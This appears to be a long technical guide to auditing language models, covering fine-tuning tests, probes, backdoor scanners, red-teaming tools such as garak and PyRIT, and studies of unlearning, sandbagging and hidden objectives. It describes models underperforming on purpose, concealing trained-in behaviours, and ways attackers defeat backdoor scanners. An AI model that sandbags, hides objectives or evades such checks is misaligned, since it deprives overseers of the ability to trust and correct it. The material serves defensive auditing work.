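Safety training may remove an ability or only teach the model to withhold it. A tester can find out which by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples in which a model answers instead of refusing, then putting the same test questions to the original and the copy. If a short round of training restores detailed, correct answers on topics the examples never covered, the original model already had the knowledge. For an open-weight model, this result shows a real threat, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same training. It also matters to an organisation that plans to fine-tune the model for its own purposes, since training on harmless data may weaken the refusals too.

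Testers rarely need to train all the weights. They can use LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, alongside each large one. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has 67 million entries, an adapter of rank 64, the size Sheshadri and colleagues used, has about 1 million.

The main danger is that training can teach the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately gave Llama 3.3 70B new habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, by training it on 3,000 conversations showing a behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. A tester who uses that much data on a behaviour cannot tell afterwards whether the model already had it. As controls, the tester can use test questions whose answers are not in the training examples, and can give the same training to a model known to lack the behaviour to see whether it appears there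 too.

Fine-tuning can also leave a hidden behaviour unchanged. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. If the training examples never include the trigger, fine-tuning does little to change how the model responds to it, and the tester sees nothing unusual before or after the training.

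### Reading activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

The tests so far judge the model by its replies. A probe tries to read what the model has registered internally, whether or not the reply shows it. It is a small classifier, usually of the form

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For the email assistant, the tester could record activations on a thousand emails, half of them with hidden instructions, and train a probe to separate the two halves. Run on new emails, the probe would show whether the model had registered an injection even when it went on to obey it.

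A probe needs labels, so the tester has to know what to look for. It may also learn an incidental difference between the two labelled groups, such as length if the emails with injections happen to be longer. The tester can check for this by trying the probe on injections from another source, written in another style.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a long list. In the standard version, its training minimises

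‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The first term penalises differences between the activations a and the reconstruction â. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most of the feature values f_i at zero. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it. The tester feeds in activations from a set of prompts and gets back a ranked list of features, with labels such as "flattery" or "French text" where the labelling has gone well.

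In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, used the method to study planted triggers that switch a model from English to French or German. They found features that separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so removing it could leave the backdoor working. Removing other features further along the same pathway did suppress the switch. A tester who wants to repair the model as well as diagnose it therefore also has to check whether removing a feature suppresses the switch.

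The Inria team knew which trigger to study, and the features are much harder to use without that knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded activations on 50 general questions, kept the 50 strongest features at each token and filtered out positions where the features had no common theme. Their investigator gained little from the remaining features or from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix (the W that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models) to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict at that point. Activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in plain words, did somewhat better on some targets.

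A signal may also travel through activations that a tester wouldn't think to check. During the original training of Gaperon-8B, an open research model, its developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the phrase's effect through the network and found that it uses a part of the activation space separate from the part that normally represents language. In the middle layers, a probe for "the model is about to write French" would therefore miss the effect.

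### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is the hardest case for ordinary testing because nobody can try every possible trigger. Microsoft's scanner, which the company described in February 2026, narrows the search by exploiting three habits of backdoored models:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random once the trigger appears.
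- It tends to have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. When a tester prompts it with only the special markers from its chat format, it often recites pieces of them, including the trigger.
- It often responds to damaged or partial versions of the trigger, in some models to a single token of it.

The scanner first gets the model to output memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by how strongly it produces the three signs, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model files but no gradients, extra training or advance knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms.

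Microsoft says its backdoor scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. The scanner has more trouble reconstructing the trigger when the output varies, as it does with a backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence against this kind of backdoor, which a careful attacker might prefer.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger could set off the backdoors it examined, so a tester may find a string that works without finding the one the attacker planted. A tester may also learn what the trigger is about but not its exact form. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model whose trigger is the word "deployment" in capitals between vertical bars.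 It ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

Khilar, an independent researcher, takes a different approach and never runs the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W − W_ref

It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model amplify many of the same tokens. So the method also scores a few clean fine-tuned versions (five are enough) and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model is above the clean average. In a test model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

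On two small models, the method ranked a real trigger token first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Attackers who knew about the method could defeat it. One attack kept the poisoning out of the layers that the scan reads and filled those layers with other changes, which cut recovery to 0 of 16. Another trained the model with the scan's own score as a penalty, and the method then failed on all eight models while the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. The method also needs a trusted base model to subtract, so it would not help with a backdoor like Gaperon's, which was there from the start.

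Some backdoors may be undetectable by any scanner. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, even one that reads all the parameters. Scanners' successes so far have been against backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples, a method that gives attackers less freedom.

### Memory and time

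Whether a tester can run any of this depends first on memory. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to get bytes:

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |

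Hofer and colleagues ran each of their experiments on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor which they list as having 144 GB of memory. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would take up 140 GB of that. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs seven H200s for the weights alone. Models such as Qwen3-235B, which use only some of their parameters for each token, run faster but still have to keep all of them in memory.

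Probes, steering vectors and Microsoft's scanner only run the model forwards, so a machine that can serve the model comfortably can usually handle them. GCG and embedding attacks also run it backwards, which requires keeping intermediate results from every layer. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, such as Llama 3.3 70B, storing one 16-bit activation array per layer for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1.3 GB, and the backward pass needs many such arrays per layer. The 4 GB left on the H200 would not be enough.

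Full fine-tuning needs the most memory. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter, counting the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.12 TB, or eight H200s, before storing any activations. LoRA avoids most of this because only the adapter needs gradients and averages. A rank-64 adapter on every large matrix of the same model has about 0.8 billion entries and needs about 13 GB on top of the frozen weights.

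Storing the weights at 4 bits each reduces the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB, so most of these tests can run on one processor. However, the results then apply to the quantized copy.

Time is the other limit. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a single-task GCG run took Hofer and colleagues about 1.5 hours, and a universal run took about 22 hours. A search that used only prompts took 0.6 hours per task and succeeded more often. Four single-task GCG runs on each of their 80 test cases come to 480 processor-hours. If time grows in proportion to parameter count, the same tests on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 8,400 hours, nearly a year on one processor.

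These computing demands help explain why so much of the evidence comes from small models. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on models with 4 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion, and Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion. *AuditBench* used a 70-billion-parameter model, but its white-box tools mostly read or steered activations. An organisation that hosts a trillion-parameter model has the access needed for every technique described here, but may only have enough computing power for those that run the model forwards. It can instead search for prompts on a smaller model from the same family, if there is one, and then try them on the large model. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, universal injections kept about three-quarters of their success when transferred from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, while single-task injections kept about 40%.

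## How automated auditing tools run against each kind of target

Most automated auditing tools need only black-box access, so the same tool can test both hosted and self-hosted models, but it doesn't use the gradients and activations that a tester can access on a self-hosted model. Four open-source tools show the main designs: garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) from Microsoft, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, and Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025.

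### One test from prompt to report

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an email assistant's model will follow an instruction written in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. In garak, the test has five stages:

1. A probe, which is garak's attack generator, writes an email containing the encoded instruction. It stores the email in a record called an attempt, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines as one unique try at breaking the target.
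2. The target adapter, which garak calls a generator, puts the prompt into the request format that the target expects.
3. The model replies, and the adapter adds the reply to the attempt.
4. A detector, which is garak's judge, checks the reply for signs that the model followed the instruction.
5. An evaluator adds up the scores for the report.

Garak logs each attempt with a status of 0 before sending it, 1 after receiving a reply and 2 after scoring it. According to garak's *Reporting*, a run also produces a list of every successful attack and a summary page with grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Some grades are relative to other models that garak's developers tested recently, so they can change when the comparison group does.

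The other tools have the same stages under different names:

| Stage | garak | PyRIT | Inspect | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Probe | Attack, with converters that rewrite the prompt | Dataset and solvers | Auditor model |
| Target adapter | Generator | Target | Model provider | Inspect's model providers |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer | Scorer | Judge model |
| Report | Log, list of successes, summary page | Stored conversations, printed results | Log of the run | Scored transcripts |

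An Inspect test is a short program that combines a dataset, a scorer and one or more solvers, which are the steps that lead to an answer. In one example from UK AISI, the model answers a question and then criticises its own answer, and a grading model scores the result. CSET notes that testers using Inspect must supply the test data and write the code for a custom evaluation, whereas garak comes with prompts ready to run.

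Petri is built on Inspect and uses a model, the auditor, instead of prepared prompts. The tester describes a scenario in plain language, such as an assistant that finds evidence of fraud in its user's inbox. The auditor writes the system prompt, plays the user, and invents the emails and the results of any tools the assistant uses. It can back up and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of behaviours. The test is safe to run because the assistant has no access to a real inbox, but the assistant may detect that the emails are invented and behave differently.

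### Adapters for hosted, web and local targets

| Tool | Hosted APIs | Generic web endpoints | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, Groq, Replicate, Hugging Face and others | REST adapter | Hugging Face models, GGUF files, Ollama, OpenAI-compatible servers |
| PyRIT | OpenAI and Azure OpenAI | HTTP target | OpenAI-compatible servers |
| Inspect | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | OpenAI-compatible endpoints; custom code for the rest | Hugging Face models, vLLM, Ollama |
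| Petri | Same as Inspect | Same as Inspect | Same as Inspect |

vLLM and Ollama are inference servers, and GGUF is a file format common for quantized models. The boundary between the hosted and local columns is thin, because many inference servers accept requests in OpenAI's format. garak's adapter for such servers points to the tester's own machine by default, and a tester can move the test to another host by changing the address. PyRIT's adapters for OpenAI also read the address from a setting, as PyRIT's *OpenAI Responses Target* shows.

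Web adapters are for applications with their own request format, such as a customer-service chatbot. To use garak's web adapter, the tester writes a request template, marks where the prompt and access key go, and names the response field that contains the reply. The adapter can also present a client certificate, which some internal company services require.

PyRIT takes a copy of a raw web request and a small function that extracts the reply. The example in PyRIT's *HTTP Target* uses a converter to escape special characters in the prompt before sending it. Otherwise, a quotation mark in an attack could break the request, and the tester would record the resulting error message as the application's answer. PyRIT's *Prompt Targets* notes that the HTTP target doesn't handle conversation history, so a multi-turn attack works only if the application stores the earlier turns itself.

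A web adapter tests the whole application, including its filters. An organisation that hosts its own model can also send the same prompts straight to the inference server. If an attack works there but fails through the application, something in front of the model stopped it. A customer of a cloud-hosted model can similarly compare the application with the provider's API, but the provider's filters will be present in both runs.

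### Fixed prompts and attacker models

A fixed set of prompts is cheap to run and easy to repeat. It can be used unchanged on two versions of a model, so any difference in their scores comes from the models or chance, not from different attacks. But the prompts do not adapt to the model's responses. In one trial by Red Hat Developer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every prompt from a set of custom garak probes, which is weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do.

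An attacker-model loop adapts by having a second model read each reply and write the next attempt. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools treated garak as a typical fixed benchmark and PyRIT as an example of setting one model against another. The difference has since narrowed, because garak now includes a loop called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester). On each turn, garak's attacker model writes four things:

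1. An observation about the target's last reply, for example that it refused because the request sounded like a burglary.
2. A thought about what that means for the goal.
3. A strategy, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel.
4. The new prompt, which is the only part the target sees.

The program keeps two histories, one with the attacker's reasoning and one with only the prompts and replies. It stops when an internal judge detects a jailbreak or after five turns, the default limit. A separate detector then scores the final turn. By default the run covers only five goals, picked at random from a public dataset, so a tester who wants broad coverage has to raise that number.

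Garak can miss successful jailbreaks if the tester runs several conversations in parallel for each goal and sets it to stop only when all of them have ended. A jailbreak that occurred earlier in just one conversation then never reaches the final detector. The default setting avoids this by stopping at the first success.

The attacker model, which writes the adversarial prompts, must be one that won't refuse the task. NCC Group's *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit* records the traffic from a PyRIT loop and notes that most models would decline to write such prompts, so PyRIT's documentation recommends "uncensored" ones. NCC Group used dolphin-llama3, a small open-weight model. GOAT's default attacker, Qwen3-4B, is also a small open-weight model and runs on the tester's machine. A tester may therefore need local hardware to run the attacker, even when the target is in the cloud.

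A weak attacker model also limits what the loop can find. If a 4-billion-parameter model fails to jailbreak a much larger one in five turns, a stronger attacker may still succeed. garak's developers recommend different models for the attacker, the target and the judge, because using one model in several roles can cause false negatives. For an older garak loop, they chose the attacker's training data with the same toxicity detector that scores the results, according to garak's documentation. The attacker and the judge therefore share a definition of toxicity, and the loop is unlikely to find anything that definition misses.

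### What breaks when the target changes

The same test prompts can work differently on a hosted model than on a local one. The simplest failures are visible, such as the error that current Claude models return when an attack uses prefill, which supplies the start of the target's reply. GOAT's version still runs because it uses an ordinary message to request that the reply start with certain words, but the target can refuse.

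Sampling settings cause more trouble because the adapter may drop them. garak's OpenAI-compatible adapter sends a temperature of 0.7 by default. Its adapter for OpenAI's reasoning models omits the temperature because most of those models reject it, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning* also notes. On Amazon Bedrock, where Claude 4 models reject temperature and top_p together, garak lets the tester list settings to leave out, and this list overrides the probe's own settings. When the temperature is dropped, a probe designed for a particular temperature will finish normally at some other one, and its score will not be comparable with the score from a local run.

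Two other defaults affect how much of a reply the judge sees:

- The OpenAI-compatible adapter limits replies to 150 tokens. A model might spend those on a polite introduction and reach the harmful part later. The adapter for reasoning models allows 1,500 tokens, but hidden reasoning counts towards OpenAI's limit and can use all of it, leaving an empty reply.
- The OpenAI-compatible adapter also tells the server to stop at the first "#" or ";". Many models use "#" to start a heading and many programming languages use ";" to end a line, so a compliant answer may stop almost immediately. The reasoning adapter drops this instruction, and the same answer arrives whole.

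Local reasoning models often put their reasoning between two markers in the same output as the answer, where a hosted API would hide it. If the tester specifies the markers, garak can remove everything between them. Otherwise, the judge may score the model's summary of a harmful request as a harmful answer.

Rate limits affect hosted targets most. At 50 requests a minute, a run of 20,000 attempts takes 6.7 hours, even if the model answers instantly. garak's web adapter retries when a server returns code 429 (too many requests).

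The web adapter also waits only 20 seconds for each reply by default. A server that produces 30 tokens a second needs about 27 seconds for an 800-token answer, so it would miss the deadline. Refusals are usually short and would arrive in time, so timeouts can remove successful attacks from the results while leaving the refusals in. The tester should first time some long, harmless answers and set the limit well above those times.

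Errors distort the results further if the tool counts them as safe replies. According to *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, each attack has a "passed" flag that is always true when the attack ends in an error, so the tester has to read a separate field to find out what happened. By contrast, garak leaves replies it cannot score out of the total and counts them separately. If 400 of 1,000 attempts end in errors and 30 succeed, the attack success rate is 3% if the tool counts errors as safe and 5% if it leaves them out.

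Excluding errors from the results can still leave some responses miscounted. An application may return "Something went wrong" as an ordinary reply, which a judge will probably score as harmless. A provider's filter may return an error code when it blocks an attack, and the block is a successful defence by the application but not by the model. garak's web adapter has a list of codes to skip, which is empty by default. Before a run, the tester should trigger a block on purpose, see what comes back and decide how to count it.

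### Where the judge runs and how often it errs

Every reply that the judge scores goes to the machine where the judge runs. By default, garak's model-based detectors use Llama 3 70B through NIM, NVIDIA's system for serving models. At least one of garak's NIM adapters uses NVIDIA's hosted API unless the tester changes the address. A tester who runs the target on an isolated machine could unintentionally send its replies to an outside company. The tester should check the judge's address before starting and can change it to that of a local server that accepts OpenAI-format requests.

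A hosted attacker model exposes the same data. NCC Group found that PyRIT sends the attacker the whole conversation with the target on every turn. A test is local only if the attacker, target, judge and logs are all local.

The judge's instructions also affect the result. In garak, one detector counts any reply other than a refusal as a success, and another requires harmful content relevant to the request. If the model answers "Sure, I can help with that" and then gives general safety advice, the first detector would probably count a success and the second would not.

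CSET found model-based scorers in more than half of the tools it surveyed, and no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the scores were. Even a fairly accurate judge can be misleading when successes are rare. If r is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes the judge catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is

r × s + (1 − r) × f

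Suppose that 1% of 20,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks as successes. It reports 180 real successes and 396 false ones, for a measured rate of 2.9% instead of 1%. garak can include the judge's error rates in its confidence intervals if they are known, but otherwise assumes the judge is perfect.

A person can remove the false successes by reading the 576 hits. The 20 missed successes are among the 19,424 replies marked safe, and the only way to estimate their number is to read a random sample. In this example, a sample of 500 would probably contain no missed successes.

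### What a run costs

Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token. A run of 20,000 single-turn attempts, each with 500 input tokens and 800 output tokens, uses 10 million input tokens and 16 million output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the run costs $40 for input and $320 for output, or $360 in total.

Reasoning adds to the output, because providers charge for reasoning tokens even when the customer cannot read them. Multi-turn attacks add to the input, because each new request usually includes the whole conversation so far. For n turns, with a new input tokens and b output tokens per turn, the total input is

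a × n(n + 1)/2 + b × n(n − 1)/2

A five-turn conversation then uses 15,500 input tokens instead of 2,500. The table is based on the assumptions that a model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens per reply when it reasons, and that later requests do not include those tokens.

| 20,000 runs of | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 10 million | 16 million | $360 |
| One turn with reasoning | 10 million | 56 million | $1,160 |
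| Five turns | 310 million | 80 million | $2,840 |
| Five turns with reasoning | 310 million | 280 million | $6,840 |

Resending the history accounts for $1,040 of the five-turn cost, though some providers discount repeated input, which would reduce it. At the same prices, a judge that reads each single-turn prompt and reply and writes a 50-token verdict adds $124, not counting its own instructions. A hosted attacker would add more, since it also rereads the conversation on every turn.

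A self-hosted model costs money by the hour, so whether it is cheaper than a hosted one depends on how busy the tester keeps the hardware. Suppose one graphics processor rents for $3 an hour and can hold the model. If the inference server handles many requests at once and produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, the 16 million output tokens of the single-turn run take 4.4 hours and cost $13. If the server answers one request at a time at 30 tokens a second, the same tokens take 148 hours and cost $444, more than the hosted run.

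The choice of adapter can determine whether requests run in parallel. garak's adapter for local Hugging Face pipelines does not support parallel attempts, while an adapter that connects to an inference server can send many requests at once. A model that needs eight processors to reach the same 1,000 tokens a second would cost $107. These figures exclude the cost of hours spent on installation, failed runs or idle machines, which can easily exceed the rent for a short test.

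A small trial run gives a better estimate than any of these assumptions. garak includes a program that counts the characters sent and received in a finished run, so the tester can run 200 attempts and multiply the counts by 100. Hidden reasoning does not appear in the replies, so the tester should take its amount from the provider's bill.

### How many attempts are enough

A run without any successful attacks still leaves room for a small success rate. The upper 95% bound is the rate p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For n independent attempts,

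(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate, p, is about 1%. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100 chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. So 300 failed attempts cannot rule out a weakness that a patient attacker would probably find. If 20,000 attempts all fail, the bound drops to 0.015%, and an attacker succeeding at that rate has a 1.5% chance over 100 tries.

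The confidence intervals that tools print may not show this. For 30 or more results, garak uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded results and measures how much the rate varies. If the recorded results contain no successes, the new samples won't either, so simple bootstrapping with a judge assumed to be perfect gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In that case, the tester should use the formula above.

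Both calculations assume independent attempts, and repeated tries of one prompt are not a random sample of everything an attacker might send. Trying each of 30 prompts ten times makes 300 attempts but covers only 30 ideas. The bound applies to those 30 prompts and provides little evidence about a new kind of attack.

garak reports a second measure, hit@k, that separates retrying a prompt from trying different prompts. It estimates the chance that at least one of k tries of the same prompt succeeds. For a prompt with n scored replies, c of them successful,

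hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If one of ten replies was harmful, hit@5 is 50%. garak averages the result over all prompts that have at least k scoreable replies.

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 10%, but hit@10, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten tries, depends on how those successes are spread across the prompts. If each prompt succeeded once, hit@10 is 100%, and an attacker could pick any prompt and keep retrying it. If ten prompts succeeded every time and the rest never did, hit@10 is 10%, and the developer can start repairs with those ten prompts.

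## Whether deeper access finds more: controlled comparisons

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their paper reviews other people's research and does not compare auditors who had deeper access with those who did not. Several later experiments make this comparison, and they give good support for fine-tuning access and much weaker support for tools that read activations. They also suggest that control over the exact text a model receives is more useful than the usual split between black-box and white-box access implies.

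### The case against black-box audits

The argument for deeper access starts from how few of the possible inputs an audit can try. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens accepts about 10^90 different prompts of 20 tokens. Testing prompts can therefore prove that a failure exists but not that the model has none, and the findings depend on the auditors' guesses about which inputs matter. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those answers.

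Deeper access adds evidence that depends less on asking the right question. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare replies to conservative and liberal users and report that they looked alike. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activations can train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no basis for treating the groups differently.

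That test will seldom give such a clear result. A capable model probably encodes what users say about their politics, because following the conversation requires it. The classifier will then succeed, and the auditor will still have to compare replies to find out whether that information affects them.

The second part of the argument is that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Transfer attacks need the gradients of another model, and other methods use many queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could calculate directly. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box audits find more problems even in systems whose users will only have black-box access. They argue separately for outside-the-box access, citing researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

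They also concede that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and that gradient attacks have a much clearer advantage on image models than on language models, where several black-box attacks are competitive. So the dispute is mostly about whether deeper access helps in practice. An auditor with the weights can do everything a black-box auditor can, so with unlimited time the extra access could not hurt. But auditors have limited time, and they can waste it on tools that give misleading output.

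### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

The best evidence on whether deeper access finds more comes from fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested it on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods meant to remove biology knowledge that could be misused. They saved several versions per method and added one model from another team, for a total of 65 models.

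They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model: two altered embeddings or activations, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to find one change that worked for every question, so that a higher score would mean recovered knowledge and not a trick that forced particular answers. The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that selected models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

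| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would have judged representation rerouting a success, because the best of the five prompt attacks raised the model's score by only two points. Fine-tuning, however, restored nearly everything the method had suppressed. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most resistant method, but the model trained with it often struggled to write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

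The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack, which most of the team could not see while designing the study. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The knowledge was probably still in the weights before fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuning examples were biology papers, which could have taught the model the answers, but the score recovered too quickly for that to be likely. No attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

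The meaning of such a result depends on how people will use the model. For an open-weight model, the 66% describes a real threat. For a hosted model without fine-tuning, the same figure is a cautious upper estimate, since customers can only send prompts and the best prompts reached 28%. The developer can still treat it as a sign that a better prompt attack might exist. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

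The experiment covers one small model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which also measures how useful the model remains afterwards.

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hides a dangerous ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging.

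One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose and three were honest. Three of the five also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the team added to mislead the auditors. The auditors were a second team, who did not know which model was which. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes on the activations, then another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The percentages are the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was underperforming.

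| Model | True behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Cedar imitated a weaker model so closely that its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes.

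Fine-tuning showed that Cedar had been performing below its ability. After training on one correct answer to a test question, it performed at its full level, and a single example could hardly have taught it that much.

The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because they now got Cedar and Maple right but Oak wrong. They ran out of time before fine-tuning any model on the hacking tasks, the only ones where Oak held back, and they never fine-tuned Yew. A later analysis by Taylor and colleagues, who by then knew the answers, suggests that the auditors would probably have classified Oak and Yew correctly with more time. The auditors also had more hours with the same models in the second phase, so better access may not explain the whole improvement.

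Fine-tuning worked better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. Training on one example restored the performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, including Baobab on difficult science questions. The example had to come from the task on which the model was holding back. Neither training on other tasks nor training the model to stop refusing worked. An auditor therefore needs at least one correct solution, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

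The probes had less effect on the outcome. They correctly flagged one underperforming model across many tasks, and the auditors would have reached somewhat better verdicts by relying on them. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to overrule their own reading of the transcripts.

An earlier auditing game had a better result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave teams different levels of access. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams and one model, the effect of access is hard to separate from skill or luck.

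### AuditBench: thousands of repeated audits

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a program so they could repeat the audit many times. Their benchmark, *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, consists of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

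Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model was then trained on evasive answers to questions about its behaviour, and the other on both evasive answers and confessions, with the confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each audit had four steps:

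1. The investigator received chat access to the target and, except in the baseline runs, one extra tool.
2. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens.
3. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. A separate model checked whether any of the ten was right.

With 16 runs on each of the 56 models, every tool had 896 attempts. These are some of the results:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
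|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefill | 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three formats without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text without chat markers. In user-turn sampling, the prompt ends with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the target writes what a user might say next. "Scaffolded" means a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts in the chosen format, sends them all to the target and returns every reply to the investigator.

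User-turn sampling can reveal a model's training data. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. When it made the target write users' messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this behaviour.

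The effect of white-box tools depended on how the target learned its behaviour and how it learned to conceal it. The third column averages five tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% success |
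| Documents | Evasive answers, with confessions to avoid | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Evasive answers | About the same | Modest gain over chat |
| Conversations | Evasive answers, with confessions to avoid | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat |

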